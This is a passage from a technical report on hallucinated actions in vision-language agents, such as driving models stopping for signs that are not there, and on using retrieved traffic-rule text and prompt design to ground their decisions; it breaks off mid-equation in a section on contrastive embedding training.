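# Hallucinated actions in vision-language agents, and the use of retrieved rule text to ground their decisions

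## What a hallucinated action is, and what retrieval adds

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language agent is a system in which a VLM's output selects or directly produces actions in a vehicle, a robot or a computer interface. Such agents sometimes act on things that are not there. For example, an agent filling in an on-screen form might click a button that the form does not have, or a car might brake for an animal on an empty road. A hallucinated action is one based on something the agent fabricated or misperceived in its input, as opposed to one that is merely a poor choice.

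One proposed remedy is to look up signs and rules instead of relying on the model's memory of them. The system searches a curated knowledge base using the current image and adds the matching rule text to the model's prompt before the model answers. Retrieval can directly help with only some of the errors behind hallucinated actions, so whether it helps depends on which error the agent has made.

### The agent loop, and a junction with no sign

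An agent works in a loop. The model receives an image and an instruction and outputs text, an action, or both. The vehicle or interface carries out the action, and the next image shows the new situation. Some recent driving systems produce text before they steer. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran three such models in the driving simulator CARLA for *VLADriveBench*. At each step, the models produced reasoning in plain words and a trajectory, which is the path the car should follow next. Models that turn images and language into actions are called vision-language-action (VLA) models.

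Suppose a car approaches a junction with no sign. The agent receives the camera image and the question "What rule applies here and what should you do?" It answers that there is a stop sign ahead and that the law requires a full stop, so the car stops.

The example is made up, but researchers have observed parts of it separately. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a model that reported a construction site where the image had none, and a case in which an advertising board at a bus stop was mistaken for a street sign. In a case study in *DriveAction* (2025), GPT-4.1 had to choose actions at traffic lights without the relevant visual and verbal information, and it generally chose to stop and wait. So a stop at a junction may be a default rather than a response to a real or hallucinated sign. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel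 and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hallucinated road user makes a vehicle slow down unnecessarily, while missing a real one can lead to disaster. Inventing a stop sign is usually a less serious mistake than inventing a right of way.

Invented content in a model's text leads to a hallucinated action only if the action depends on it. Nguyen and colleagues found driving models whose text contained inventions that had little bearing on their actions. When a pedestrian stood or walked in the car's lane, one model, ORION, mentioned things that weren't there in about 50 to 72% of cases, depending on distance, against 17 to 21% for two versions of another model, Alpamayo. Yet the meaning of ORION's reasoning had little effect on the car's planned path. When the researchers took a passage that made the model brake and shuffled its words into nonsense, the effect on the path stayed almost the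 same.

Alpamayo v1.5 hallucinated less, but its hallucinations affected its driving more. On an empty suburban road, it got stuck in all four trials while its reasoning included non-existent speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text telling the car to accelerate, it completed the route every time. On an empty city street, they inserted a non-existent car into the reasoning, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle was about 20 metres behind its position in the unaltered run. Alpamayo's developers trained it on real-world driving data, so the simulator was unfamiliar to it, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper bound. The experiments still show that false text in the model's reasoning can stop a car.

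### A definition and a test

The definition closest to the one above comes from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which studied text-only agents that use large language models to handle websites, office chat and code. In that paper, an action is hallucinated if it is unfaithful to at least one of three things: the agent's task instructions, the history of its earlier steps and their results, or its current observation of the environment. Calling made-up functions is unfaithful to the instructions, redoing a completed step is unfaithful to the history, and clicking a button that is not on the page is unfaithful to the observation. By extension, stopping for a sign that is not in the camera image is also unfaithful to the observation.

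Hallucinated actions are therefore a subset of wrong actions. An agent can perceive everything correctly and still fail because it does not know the software or because its plan is bad (the paper's example is an agent that tries to move without first standing up). At the junction, an agent that correctly reports no sign and a clear road, then stops anyway, has chosen badly without hallucinating. Zhang and colleagues describe a wrong action as one that leads to an unwanted or failed outcome. Read strictly, this excludes a lucky stop, where the car halts for an imaginary sign just as a cyclist crosses in front of it. It seems better to count that stop as wrong too, since nothing the agent had seen gave it a reason to stop.

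Testing for such actions is difficult because runs of the same task differ each time, so the team tested models on fixed snapshots of single decisions. They ran agents on tasks in six existing test environments, reviewed the recorded runs by hand, and kept steps where a known trigger was present and the input held enough evidence for a correct choice. For each step, they saved the agent's complete input as a snapshot. A language model, o4-mini, then made more snapshots by rewriting part of the observation, for instance by replacing one unanswerable question from a colleague with another. Every model under test receives the same snapshots and produces one next action for each.

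The judge is also o4-mini. It receives the action, the agent's written thinking and a scoring guide for that type of trigger. It scores a faithful action 2, a hallucinated one 0, and behaviour in between, such as continuing to search without progress, 1. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0. Overall rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.44 across the models in the results table. DeepSeek-reasoner had the lowest rate, but its evaluation was incomplete because some snapshots exceeded its context window. Among models with complete runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 0.29.

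The rates vary a good deal with the trigger. They were highest overall, at 0.35 to 0.65, when the user asked for something that the environment could not provide, such as filling in a field that the form lacked. This trigger is the most similar to the junction example, where the question assumes that some rule is on display. Pop-up advertisements almost never misled most models. But the pop-ups appeared as lines in a text outline of the page, and Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier visual tests in which agents were easily distracted.

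These rates do not show how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work, because the snapshots come from situations known to cause trouble. The judge agreed with human labels on 75.6% of 160 checked samples. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none received images. The definition therefore applies to cars and robots better than the rates do.

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to vision by testing agents that act on screenshots. Before any corrective training, three such agents hallucinated in roughly 39 to 58% of responses to a pool of error-prone queries, depending on the agent and on which of three VLMs judged the responses. The judges' own accuracy against expert labels ranged from 60 to 81%. The paper uses a wider definition of hallucination, so these higher figures don't show that adding images makes agents hallucinate more. An action counts if the agent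 overconfidently prefers it to one that is clearly better on the same information, and the categories include ignored instructions and broken logic as well as non-existent screen elements. The definition's standard of comparison is worth keeping, since it judges an action against the best choice available to someone with the same view. By that standard, a driving agent that misses a sign hidden behind a lorry has not hallucinated.

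Hallucination rates also depend on the unit counted. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) found fabricated facts supporting the final decision in 12.6% of trajectories across eight agents, where each trajectory is a whole run. The paper's framework is also called MIRAGE.

### Other meanings of the same words

In robotics, "action hallucination" can mean something different. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines it as an action that breaks physical or environmental constraints, such as a grasp that passes through a solid object. Formally, an oracle f_phys(s, a) returns 1 if action a is physically valid from the true state s and 0 otherwise, and every action that scores 0 is a hallucination.

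In their main results, the robot's policy receives the true state, so it cannot misperceive its surroundings, but it still produces some invalid actions. Many robot models turn random noise into an action through a continuous mapping. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right. If some noise values lead to the left path and others to the right, the values between them must lead to actions in between, and some of those go through the island. A model that covers both safe routes therefore gives some probability to an impossible one, and no amount of rule text would prevent this. By this definition, the stop at the junction is not a hallucination, since braking to a halt is physically valid.

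*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure much closer to the imaginary stop sign. In state hallucination, a robot acts as if it had reached a state that it never reached. The gripper closes on empty air, travels to the destination and opens there, while the object is still where it started. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, 70% of runs with OpenVLA and 40% of runs with π0.5 contained at least one such event, but the models ran in different simulators, so the two rates can't be fairly compared. The researchers exclude grasps that touch the object and slip, so the figures don't include ordinary fumbles.

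Other papers use the term more broadly. *STAR* (2026) applies it to robots with weak visual grounding that act on the wrong object. *StateMirror* (2026) applies it to coding agents whose commands do not match the actual environment. This text-only use is close to the one adopted here. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) uses "action-level hallucination" for cases where a model takes no action itself but misdescribes one it is watching, such as by saying "catching" instead of "throwing".

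From here on, a hallucinated action is one based on something the agent fabricated or misperceived, whether or not the action is physically possible. Retrieved rule text changes the information the model has when it chooses an action, so a useful definition ties the action to the agent's understanding of its situation. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) draw much the same line in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They count an agent as hallucinating when it has a false belief about its environment, and they call a bad action based on correct beliefs a planning error. They also treat as separate the case of an agent that has correct beliefs but ignores its goal, which Zhang and colleagues would count as unfaithful to instructions. This report uses the narrower definition and excludes that case, because an agent that disregards an instruction it has understood has not made anything up.

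Liu and colleagues argue that before anyone can call a claim false, it must be clear which "reference world" decides the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. At a junction, the reference world consists of the scene and the local traffic law, but the camera shows only the scene.

### Three errors that look alike from the pavement

The original junction has no sign, but the agent reports one. The image alone is enough to refute this report.

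If the same junction has a real yield sign, the agent might identify it correctly but then state that drivers must always come to a complete stop there. This is an invented rule, one that does not exist or does not apply to the place. Looking more closely at the image would not correct this error, because the sign's meaning is set by law and the image shows only the sign.

With the yield sign still in place, the agent may also correctly report the sign, state that it must give way to crossing traffic, note that no traffic is coming, and stop anyway. This is a wrong action drawn from a correct rule, and it is not a hallucination in the sense used here. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on agents in industrial workflows, does count reasoning that does not follow from its premises as a hallucination, even when the premises are correct.

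All three cars do the same thing, so an observer needs the agent's stated reasons to tell the errors apart. However, ORION suggests that those reasons may have little to do with how the agent drives.

Rule text can directly supply what is missing only when the agent has invented a rule. An agent that misremembers the yield-sign rule can read the correct wording in its prompt. An agent that has made up a stop sign needs to read the image correctly, and accurate text about stop signs won't correct that mistake. If the system retrieves the stop-sign rule for an empty junction, the text may even reinforce the error. If the agent already has the right rule but misapplies it, a second copy adds nothing.

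### Retrieval in three steps

An agent that must follow signs can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a general technique that fetches text from a store and adds it to the prompt before the model answers.

1. **Store.** People compile a knowledge base. An entry might hold a reference picture of a yield sign, the text of the rule, and the country or state where that rule applies.
2. **Search.** When the agent meets a new scene, the system compares the current image with the entries, by way of lists of numbers that stand for images, and returns the closest.
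3. **Add to the prompt.** The system places the rule text from that entry beside the image and the question, and the model answers with all of it in view.

Retrieval supplies rule text before the model answers and does not change the model. A rule database can also be used to check a finished answer. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) raises this option when it lists traffic-rule databases among the external sources for validating a model's output.

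In Liu and colleagues' terms, retrieval enlarges the part of the reference world that the model can see. They infer that it should help a great deal when the truth is in documents, and barely at all when the truth is the state of an environment the agent is moving through. Their position paper doesn't test this with an experiment, but the reasoning fits the junction well. A model can retrieve the rule for what a yield sign requires, but not whether there is a yield sign at this corner.

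Even when the retrieved text is correct, a model may not follow it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who places "Freedonia" on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a film and has no real capital. The model has this document in its prompt but accepts the user's false premise and names a capital anyway. Zhang and colleagues warn that adding external knowledge may even make agents less faithful by encouraging them to rely on prior knowledge over the context they are given, though they do not test this.

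A designer therefore has to decide when the model should rely on the image and when on the retrieved text. For traffic signs, it is sensible to use the image to determine whether a sign is present and the text to determine what the sign requires. If the prompt only puts a stop-sign rule next to a picture of an empty junction, the model has to work this out itself.

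## Why open-ended prompts draw out signs and rules that are not there

At the junction with no sign, the agent had to answer "What rule applies here and what should you do?" This prompt is open-ended, meaning that the model can name any object, rule or action. It also implies that some rule is on display. The wording therefore makes some answers more likely than others regardless of the image, and any rule text that a system retrieves is added to an already biased prompt.

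### From the question to the invented sign

A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the image, the prompt and the tokens it has already written, then picks one of the likely ones. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it picked. The image can only make the model more or less likely to name a sign, and no step checks whether that sign is in the picture.

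An open-ended prompt also draws out signs and rules that are not there, because the name of a rule is a more natural reply to "What rule applies here?" than "none". Training probably strengthens this habit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* that the things a question mentions should normally be in the image, since otherwise nobody could answer it. A model trained on such questions has had little practice replying that there is nothing to describe.

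The answer that a model finds likely from the wording alone is its language prior. A difference of logarithms measures how far the image moves the model away from that prior:

image's contribution = log p(answer | image, prompt) − log p(answer | prompt)

The first term uses the probability of an answer given both the image and the prompt, and the second uses its probability given only the prompt. The difference is positive if the image makes the answer more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the image doesn't change the probability.

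Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model considers three answers at the junction. From the wording alone, it gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.70, "yield sign" 0.25 and "no sign" 0.05. It then receives a clear picture of the empty junction, which favours "no sign" over each of the others by a factor of six. Multiplying 0.05 by six gives 0.30, and rescaling the three values to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24. The image therefore adds log 0.24 − log 0.05, or about 1.57, to the natural log probability of "no sign", and about −0.22 to that of "stop sign". Despite this large shift toward the correct answer, "stop sign" is still the most probable, so the model reports one.

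A small or distant sign gives the model less visual evidence. If the junction has a yield sign so far away that the image favours "yield sign" by a factor of only two, the same arithmetic gives 0.56 for "stop sign" and 0.40 for "yield sign", so the model names the wrong sign. If the sign is close and the factor is 20, "yield sign" gets 0.87 and the model names it correctly.

Real models don't store the prior and the visual evidence separately, so the multiplication is only an illustration. The definition applies to any model that exposes its probabilities, but computing the second term requires running the model without the image.

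### Answering without the image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (ICCV 2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues did such runs on 12 VLMs with DriveBench, a collection of driving questions. They measured accuracy, which is a cruder measure of the image's contribution than probabilities are.

In supplementary tests, Xie and colleagues evaluated DriveLM-Agent, a driving model trained on the DriveLM-nuScenes question set. The set's perception questions are multiple choice and concern the movement of another road user, with options such as "going ahead" and "turn left". The model answered 95.56% correctly with the camera images, and 90.72% correctly when they set all visual features to zero, so that nothing from the cameras reached the language part of the model.

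The distribution of correct answers explains most of this. "Going ahead" dominates both the training and the test questions, and the researchers note that giving this answer every time can score over 90% on questions about motion. The model had learned the most common answer and kept giving it when the image was removed. It could do this without any skill at guessing street scenes from text, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a model uses the image.

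When every pixel was set to zero, making the picture black, accuracy fell to 64.91%, about 26 points below the run with zeroed features. A black picture still produces features, probably ones unlike anything in the training data, and these may disturb the model's habitual answer. The term log p(answer | prompt) therefore depends on how the experimenter removes the image.

For the main benchmark, Xie and colleagues chose 200 frames with a more even spread of answers and removed cases that people found confusing. They then replaced the images with black ones. The table gives the percentage of perception questions that each model answered correctly. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

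| Model | Normal image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People shown clear images answered 93.3% of a sample of these questions correctly. Four of the models did about as well with a black picture as with a real one, though that doesn't prove they gave the same answers. LLaVA-1.5 said "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. Other models could use hints in the wording, because each question gives the camera and the object's position in the frame, and a car in the middle of the front view is usually driving straight ahead.

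The other three lost much of their accuracy. Scores as low as 17.5% and 23.5% suggest that these models sometimes declined to choose, which is the right response to a black image, but accuracy figures don't separate refusals from mistakes. In DriveBench, the 72B version of Qwen2-VL depended on the image far more than the 7B version did, so the figures don't support a simple link between size and language priors. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* suggests such a link as one possible reason why two kinds of visual hint helped a 7B model but not a 32B one.

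Models can also score nearly as well on free-text questions without the image. On open-ended planning questions, such as what the car should do next, GPT-4o scored 75.75 out of 100 with images and 73.21 without them. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and Xie and colleagues themselves doubt that such scores reflect reliability. Advice to carry on at a lower speed is acceptable on most streets, so a grader can reward it even if the model received no image.

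These tests cover motion and manoeuvres and don't count invented signs. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may rely less on the wording of the question. Still, the results show that a model's fluent, plausible answer about a street can come almost entirely from the question.

### When the question mentions something that is not there

At the junction, unlike in DriveBench, the picture is intact, but the question doesn't fit it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this modality conflict, meaning that the text and the image contain inconsistent information. In an object conflict, the text mentions something the image lacks. Their example is a photograph of a dog surfing, with the question "What color is the ball?" There is no ball, but a model may reply that it is green.

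GPT-4o-mini generated the test questions by taking existing questions about photographs and replacing an object, an attribute or a relationship with one that didn't match the picture. Human annotators then checked the results. An answer counted as hallucinated if it assumed that the missing thing existed. On 2,000 test questions, the hallucination rate ranged from about 41% to 93%, depending on the model tested and on which of two language models judged the answers. GPT-4o's rate was 57% with one judge and 59% with the other.

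These rates apply only to questions with a false premise. They also combine three kinds of conflict. The models handled missing objects best and false relationships worst, so the rate for missing objects alone must be lower than the overall figures. "What rule applies here?" is also a less leading question, because it names no object. Asking a model "How far away is the stop sign?" at a junction without one would be closer to the questions tested.

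A wrongly retrieved stop-sign rule could create the same kind of conflict because it puts the words "stop sign" into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested false questions rather than retrieved text, so their rates don't directly apply to this case.

The training experiments in the same paper give some support to the idea that models lack practice in answering "it isn't there". After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples in which the correct reply pointed out the conflict, LLaVA-v1.5's hallucination rate fell from 93% to 59%, as scored by the same judge. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies that agreed with the reference answer, lowered the rate to 34%. One older model, InstructBLIP, did not improve with fine-tuning, so lack of practice isn't the whole explanation.

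### Naming a button that fits the plan

An agent adds its own expectations to those in the question. Because it has a goal, it may name whatever would help it reach that goal. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model.

The agent worked on live websites. At every step, the prompt listed the actions possible on the page for the model to choose from. The researchers counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated. In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". The invented elements most often had names that suited the agent's goal, such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find".

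The model seems to settle on a hallucinated action before it writes anything. Aghzal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt. Given one hallucinated and one valid case, the classifier would rank the hallucinated one as more suspect about 80% of the time. Shifting the model's activity away from the hallucination pattern later, as it began to name the page element, corrected 85% of the hallucinated actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The correction was much less effective when the researchers changed the layout of the action list, so it is not a general way to control hallucination.

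The list did influence the model, because its choices changed when the researchers disrupted the internal signals from the list. But in about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover the choice from its own history. When the researchers removed the agent's chosen valid action from the list, the agent named something not on the list in 38% of cases. In the rest, it presumably chose another listed action, as it should.

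The main lesson for vision-language agents is that listing the permitted answers in the prompt does not confine the model to them. The rate is weak evidence about cars because it comes from one small model, although Aghzal and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models also fabricated page elements. The web agent also had an exact, written account of what was available, whereas a camera image requires interpretation, which could make fabrication more common. On the other hand, a junction usually offers fewer plausible things to name than a web page does. The consequences also differ, because a click on a button that doesn't exist fails and a program outside the model can reject it, but a car can carry out a stop for a sign that doesn't exist.

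### False claims in driving models' reasoning

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 730 pieces of reasoning that Alpamayo 1.5 produced when nobody was trying to mislead it. This is the driving model that stalled over imaginary speed bumps in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Another model, Claude Opus 5, received the same camera frames and judged 24.1% of the pieces incorrect.

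This error rate includes invented signs, which the judge's instructions list as one kind of error, but the researchers didn't count them separately. A piece of reasoning also failed if it described the scene correctly but proposed the wrong manoeuvre. To find scenes on which the model was unreliable, the researchers drew six samples per scene and kept the scenes where the samples contradicted each other. The 730 pieces appear to come from these scenes, so the error rate on ordinary roads is probably lower. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter and rejected about 32% of the reasoning on 100 randomly chosen scenes.

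One published example resembles the junction in reverse. There was a stop sign ahead, but Alpamayo's reasoning was to move left because a stopped vehicle was blocking part of its lane. There was no such vehicle, and all six samples for that scene were wrong. The invented vehicle replaced the real sign in the reasoning, so this mistake could lead the car to steer around an obstacle that isn't there and miss a stop.

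Karnik and colleagues tested whether better reasoning leads to better driving. They trained a second model to predict, while Alpamayo was still generating its reasoning, whether that reasoning would be correct. When the predicted chance was low, the system favoured words that the second model rated more highly. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In simulation, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67% on 300 difficult clips, but the change over all 888 clips was small and not statistically significant.

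The researchers chose the difficult clips because the original model strayed far from the recorded route in them, and results on clips chosen this way often improve by chance on a second run. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in collisions, however, because a comparison method that took about as long to run left the collision rate on these clips at 15.33%. That method picked the best of four complete pieces of reasoning.

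In one case, Alpamayo was about to turn left and planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the arrow for its own lane was yellow. The green light was real, but Alpamayo applied it to the wrong lane. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with text that named the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path changed and the car slowed down.

The same method made no such difference to a robot arm. DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before moving, improved from 69.3% to 90.2% accuracy about whether it was holding an object, but its task success rate stayed at about 78 to 79%. In a separate test, replacing its reasoning with gibberish did not significantly reduce its success rate either. Changing the text did change the gripper commands, but not reliably in the direction the text called for. In that respect the arm resembles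 the driving model ORION.

### Not knowing a rule and inventing one

A model might state a false rule because it has never learned the right one. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tests whether models know the rules with DriveQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The text questions come from driver's handbooks for all 50 US states and Washington, DC. For the image questions, the researchers added 220 types of US traffic sign to a driving simulator and placed vehicles at intersections.

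GPT-4o identified the correct sign or its meaning about 94% of the time, but got only 50 to 60% of questions about right of way at intersections correct, depending on the layout and the camera angle. Several smaller models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy on signs fell from 94.1% to 79.4% when the wrong options came from the same category as the right one. On real street photographs, where signs could be partly hidden or badly lit, it scored 84.7%.

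DriveQA also offers a little evidence about sign size. After fine-tuning, all four smaller models did best on temporary traffic-control signs, such as those at roadworks. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the signs' orange background and usually larger size, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

On the text questions, adding handbook passages to prompts that already asked for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 72.2 to 76.9% for Gemma-2 9B and from 48.9 to 64.2% for Llama-3.2 3B. These tests show that text can make up for missing knowledge, but because the search started from a written question, they don't show whether a camera image would lead to the right passage.

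None of these results measure how often a model invents signs or rules. Every sign question shows a sign and lists the correct answer among the options, so a model never has to say that there is no sign. A model could score perfectly and still report a yield sign at a junction that has none. GPT-4o's results make this plausible, since it recognised about 94% of DriveQA's simulated signs but accepted more than half of the false premises in the modality-conflict test. The two tests used different images and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would show a model the same junction with and without the sign, and ask each time what is there and what a driver must do.

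### What a narrower prompt can do

Before building a retrieval system, a designer can try to reduce hallucinations by changing the question. The simplest change is to tell the model to look first. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues told models to check whether the image contained the things mentioned before answering. As scored by one judge, the hallucination rate fell from about 70% to 51% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 52% to 40% for Qwen2-VL 7B, but barely changed for GPT-4o. It rose from 47% to 62% for Qwen2-VL 2B, so the instruction can increase hallucinations and needs testing on each model.

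Mentioning the quality of the image can also change the answer. In DriveBench, Xie and colleagues mentioned the image problem, such as snow, in the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on perception questions then fell for 14 of the 15 types of image damage, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average. The models were replying more often that they couldn't tell, which the benchmark marks as an error. For an agent in heavy snow, however, that answer is more useful than a confident guess. The change also suggests that some models can detect a bad image but don't mention it unless the question does.

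*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* goes further and gives the model a list of every object it may mention. Each entry, called an "anchor", gives the object's type, position, distance and state. The system prompt calls the anchors the "only valid set of objects" and forbids the model to add others. The complete system also included close-up images, information about the car's own motion and separate instructions for each kind of question. It raised a 32B model's score from 52.82 to 67.37.

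How much the list contributed is unclear. In the closest comparison, adding object descriptions and drawn boxes together raised the overall score from 56.94 to 58.22. On questions about objects, perception scores rose by about seven points, but planning scores fell by about 15. *Robust Driving QA* reports fewer hallucinations in practice but gives no count.

A bigger difficulty for road use is that the list came from the annotations of the nuScenes dataset, whereas a car on the road would have to produce it with its own detectors. The prompt would still describe the list as complete, even if the detectors had missed something. The printed example contains cars, pedestrians and a motorcycle but no traffic signs, so a model that took such a list literally would have to deny that a real stop sign was there. The prompt also forbids words such as "maybe" and "likely", so the model cannot express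 doubt about a distant sign.

Limiting a model to a fixed set of answers makes its output easier to check and, if the model obeys, prevents it from naming a sign outside the set. But if every option is a sign, a model that obeys will name one even at a junction that has none. LLaVA-1.5's constant answer of "going ahead" shows that a model can also choose an option without using the image, and the web agent shows that a model may ignore the options.

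An explicit "none visible" option deals with the empty junction by making the missing answer available, but it also changes the prior, which has a drawback. The table below extends the made-up example. The second prompt is "Which sign is visible: stop, yield or none?", and its wording alone is assumed to give "none" a probability of 0.50. Within each row, both prompts have the same visual evidence. Each cell gives the probabilities of "stop", "yield" and "none", in that order.

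| What the camera shows | "What rule applies here?" | "Stop, yield or none?" |
|---|---|---|
| No image, wording alone | 0.70 / 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.15 / 0.50 |
| Clear view, no sign | 0.56 / 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.04 / 0.86 |
| Distant yield sign | 0.56 / 0.40 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.26 / 0.43 |
| Near yield sign | 0.12 / 0.87 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.78 / 0.13 |

At the empty junction, the model invents a stop sign when given the open question but correctly reports "none" when given the narrower one. With the distant yield sign, both prompts fail. The open question leads the model to report a stop sign, so the car stops when it may not need to. The narrower question leads it to report nothing, so the car may fail to give way, which is usually more dangerous. A third option, such as "too far away to tell", could help if the agent responds by slowing down and looking again.

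The experiments described here don't show how large either effect is in a real model, because none of them varies only the openness of the prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues come close with their instruction to check, but the false premise stays in the question. A controlled comparison would give the same current models the same junctions, some with signs and some without, and change only the wording and the permitted answers. It would have to count missed signs as well as invented ones, since a prompt that makes a model always answer "none" would eliminate invented signs but miss every real one.

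## How an image is matched to a rule in the knowledge base

The design begins with the entries, because a lookup can return only what the knowledge base contains. The system must be able to find a traffic sign's entry from a camera image, and the model must be able to determine from the entry's text what a driver has to do at that place.

### What an entry holds

The table shows a possible entry for a yield sign. The rule is a simplified example, not the wording of any traffic code.

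| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pictures | The official drawing, and photographs by day, at night and from an angle | The search compares the camera image with these |
| Official sign code | R1-2 | Links the pictures to the rule |
| Rule text | "If a yield sign faces your lane, slow down and give way to traffic on the road you are entering. Stop if you need to." | Goes into the prompt |
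| Conditions | No police officer is directing traffic | Says when the rule does not apply |
| Jurisdiction | Ohio | Keeps out rules from other places |
| Permitted actions | Slow down, stop, proceed when clear | Lets a later check compare the chosen action with the rule |
| Version date | 1 March 2026 | Shows whether the entry may be out of date |

Some existing systems store only part of this. *SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a knowledge base built from the 303 regulatory signs in Ohio's official sign manual. Each entry holds a written description of the sign and its code, such as R2-1 for a speed limit, but no rule text. Once a system has settled on a code, it could still find the rule by looking up the code and state in an ordinary table, without having to judge similarity.

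Zhu and colleagues describe a speed limit sign as showing "a two-digit number" instead of 50, so that one entry matches every such sign. The entry therefore can't contain the limit itself, only a rule not to exceed the number shown, and the model still has to read that number from the image. If it reads 80 where the sign shows 50, the retrieved text won't correct it.

Two places can use the same sign with different rules, which makes jurisdiction difficult to handle. The driver-assistance system in *MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which makes suggestions to the driver but never steers or brakes, uses a store that records where each rule applies. The store holds short texts of three kinds: traffic rules for particular jurisdictions, vehicle limits, and driver preferences. Each text carries its source, jurisdiction, vehicle configuration and clause number, and the model has to record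 which clauses it used. Wang and colleagues keep these texts outside the model because rules differ between markets and change often, so maintaining them through training would be expensive.

MILD includes the jurisdiction in the search query, along with the driving mode, the driver's profile and the hazards in the scene. This makes local rules more likely to be retrieved, but the search ranks rules by similarity, so a rule from a neighbouring state could still rank high if the rest of its wording fits. If the car's location is known, a stricter design could remove every entry from other jurisdictions before the search starts.

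### Who writes the rule text, and how

The official sign manual provides the drawings and codes, but a traffic code usually sets out drivers' duties, in sentences full of exceptions and cross-references. People who know the local law have to turn these sentences into text that a model can use, and withdraw entries when the law changes. Withdrawing entries is fairly easy with a separate store, since Zhu and colleagues can add or remove a type of sign without retraining anything.

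A language model could write the first drafts of the rule text, but people would have to check them. To train MILD, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 draft reference suggestions for driving situations, then reviewed the drafts by hand and revised 68.5% of them at least once. The rate could be quite different for rules than for suggestions.

There are two reasons to keep the text short. First, each additional passage takes time to process, and more text eventually stops helping. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of retrieved text in MILD's prompt, human raters judged its suggestions to be better with a modest amount than with very little, but with more text the ratings levelled off while the response time kept growing. Second, some matching models read only the first few dozen words, which matters if the system searches the rule text itself.

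The rule text should also be conditional. "Stop at the stop sign" implies that there is one, and a model may treat that as true even when it is false, as in the tests of modality conflict. "If a stop sign faces your lane, stop" leaves the model to determine from the image whether the sign is there. This precaution takes almost no effort, but it is based on reasoning, not on a measured effect of the wording.

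### Turning pictures and text into comparable numbers

To search the knowledge base with a camera image, the system must measure how similar two items are. It uses an embedding model, which turns each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar items should get embeddings that are close together. The individual numbers usually have no meaning a person could name, and only comparisons between whole embeddings matter.

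The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and an entry embedding e, it is

sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

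An embedding model learns what counts as similar from examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has one part that reads images and another that reads text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. In each training step it received 32,768 images and their texts. The training raised the similarity of every image to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other 32,767. This is contrastive training. For image i, the quantity that training reduces is

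lossᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(imageᵢ, textᵢ) / t) / Σⱼ exp(sim(imageᵢ, textⱼ) / t) ]

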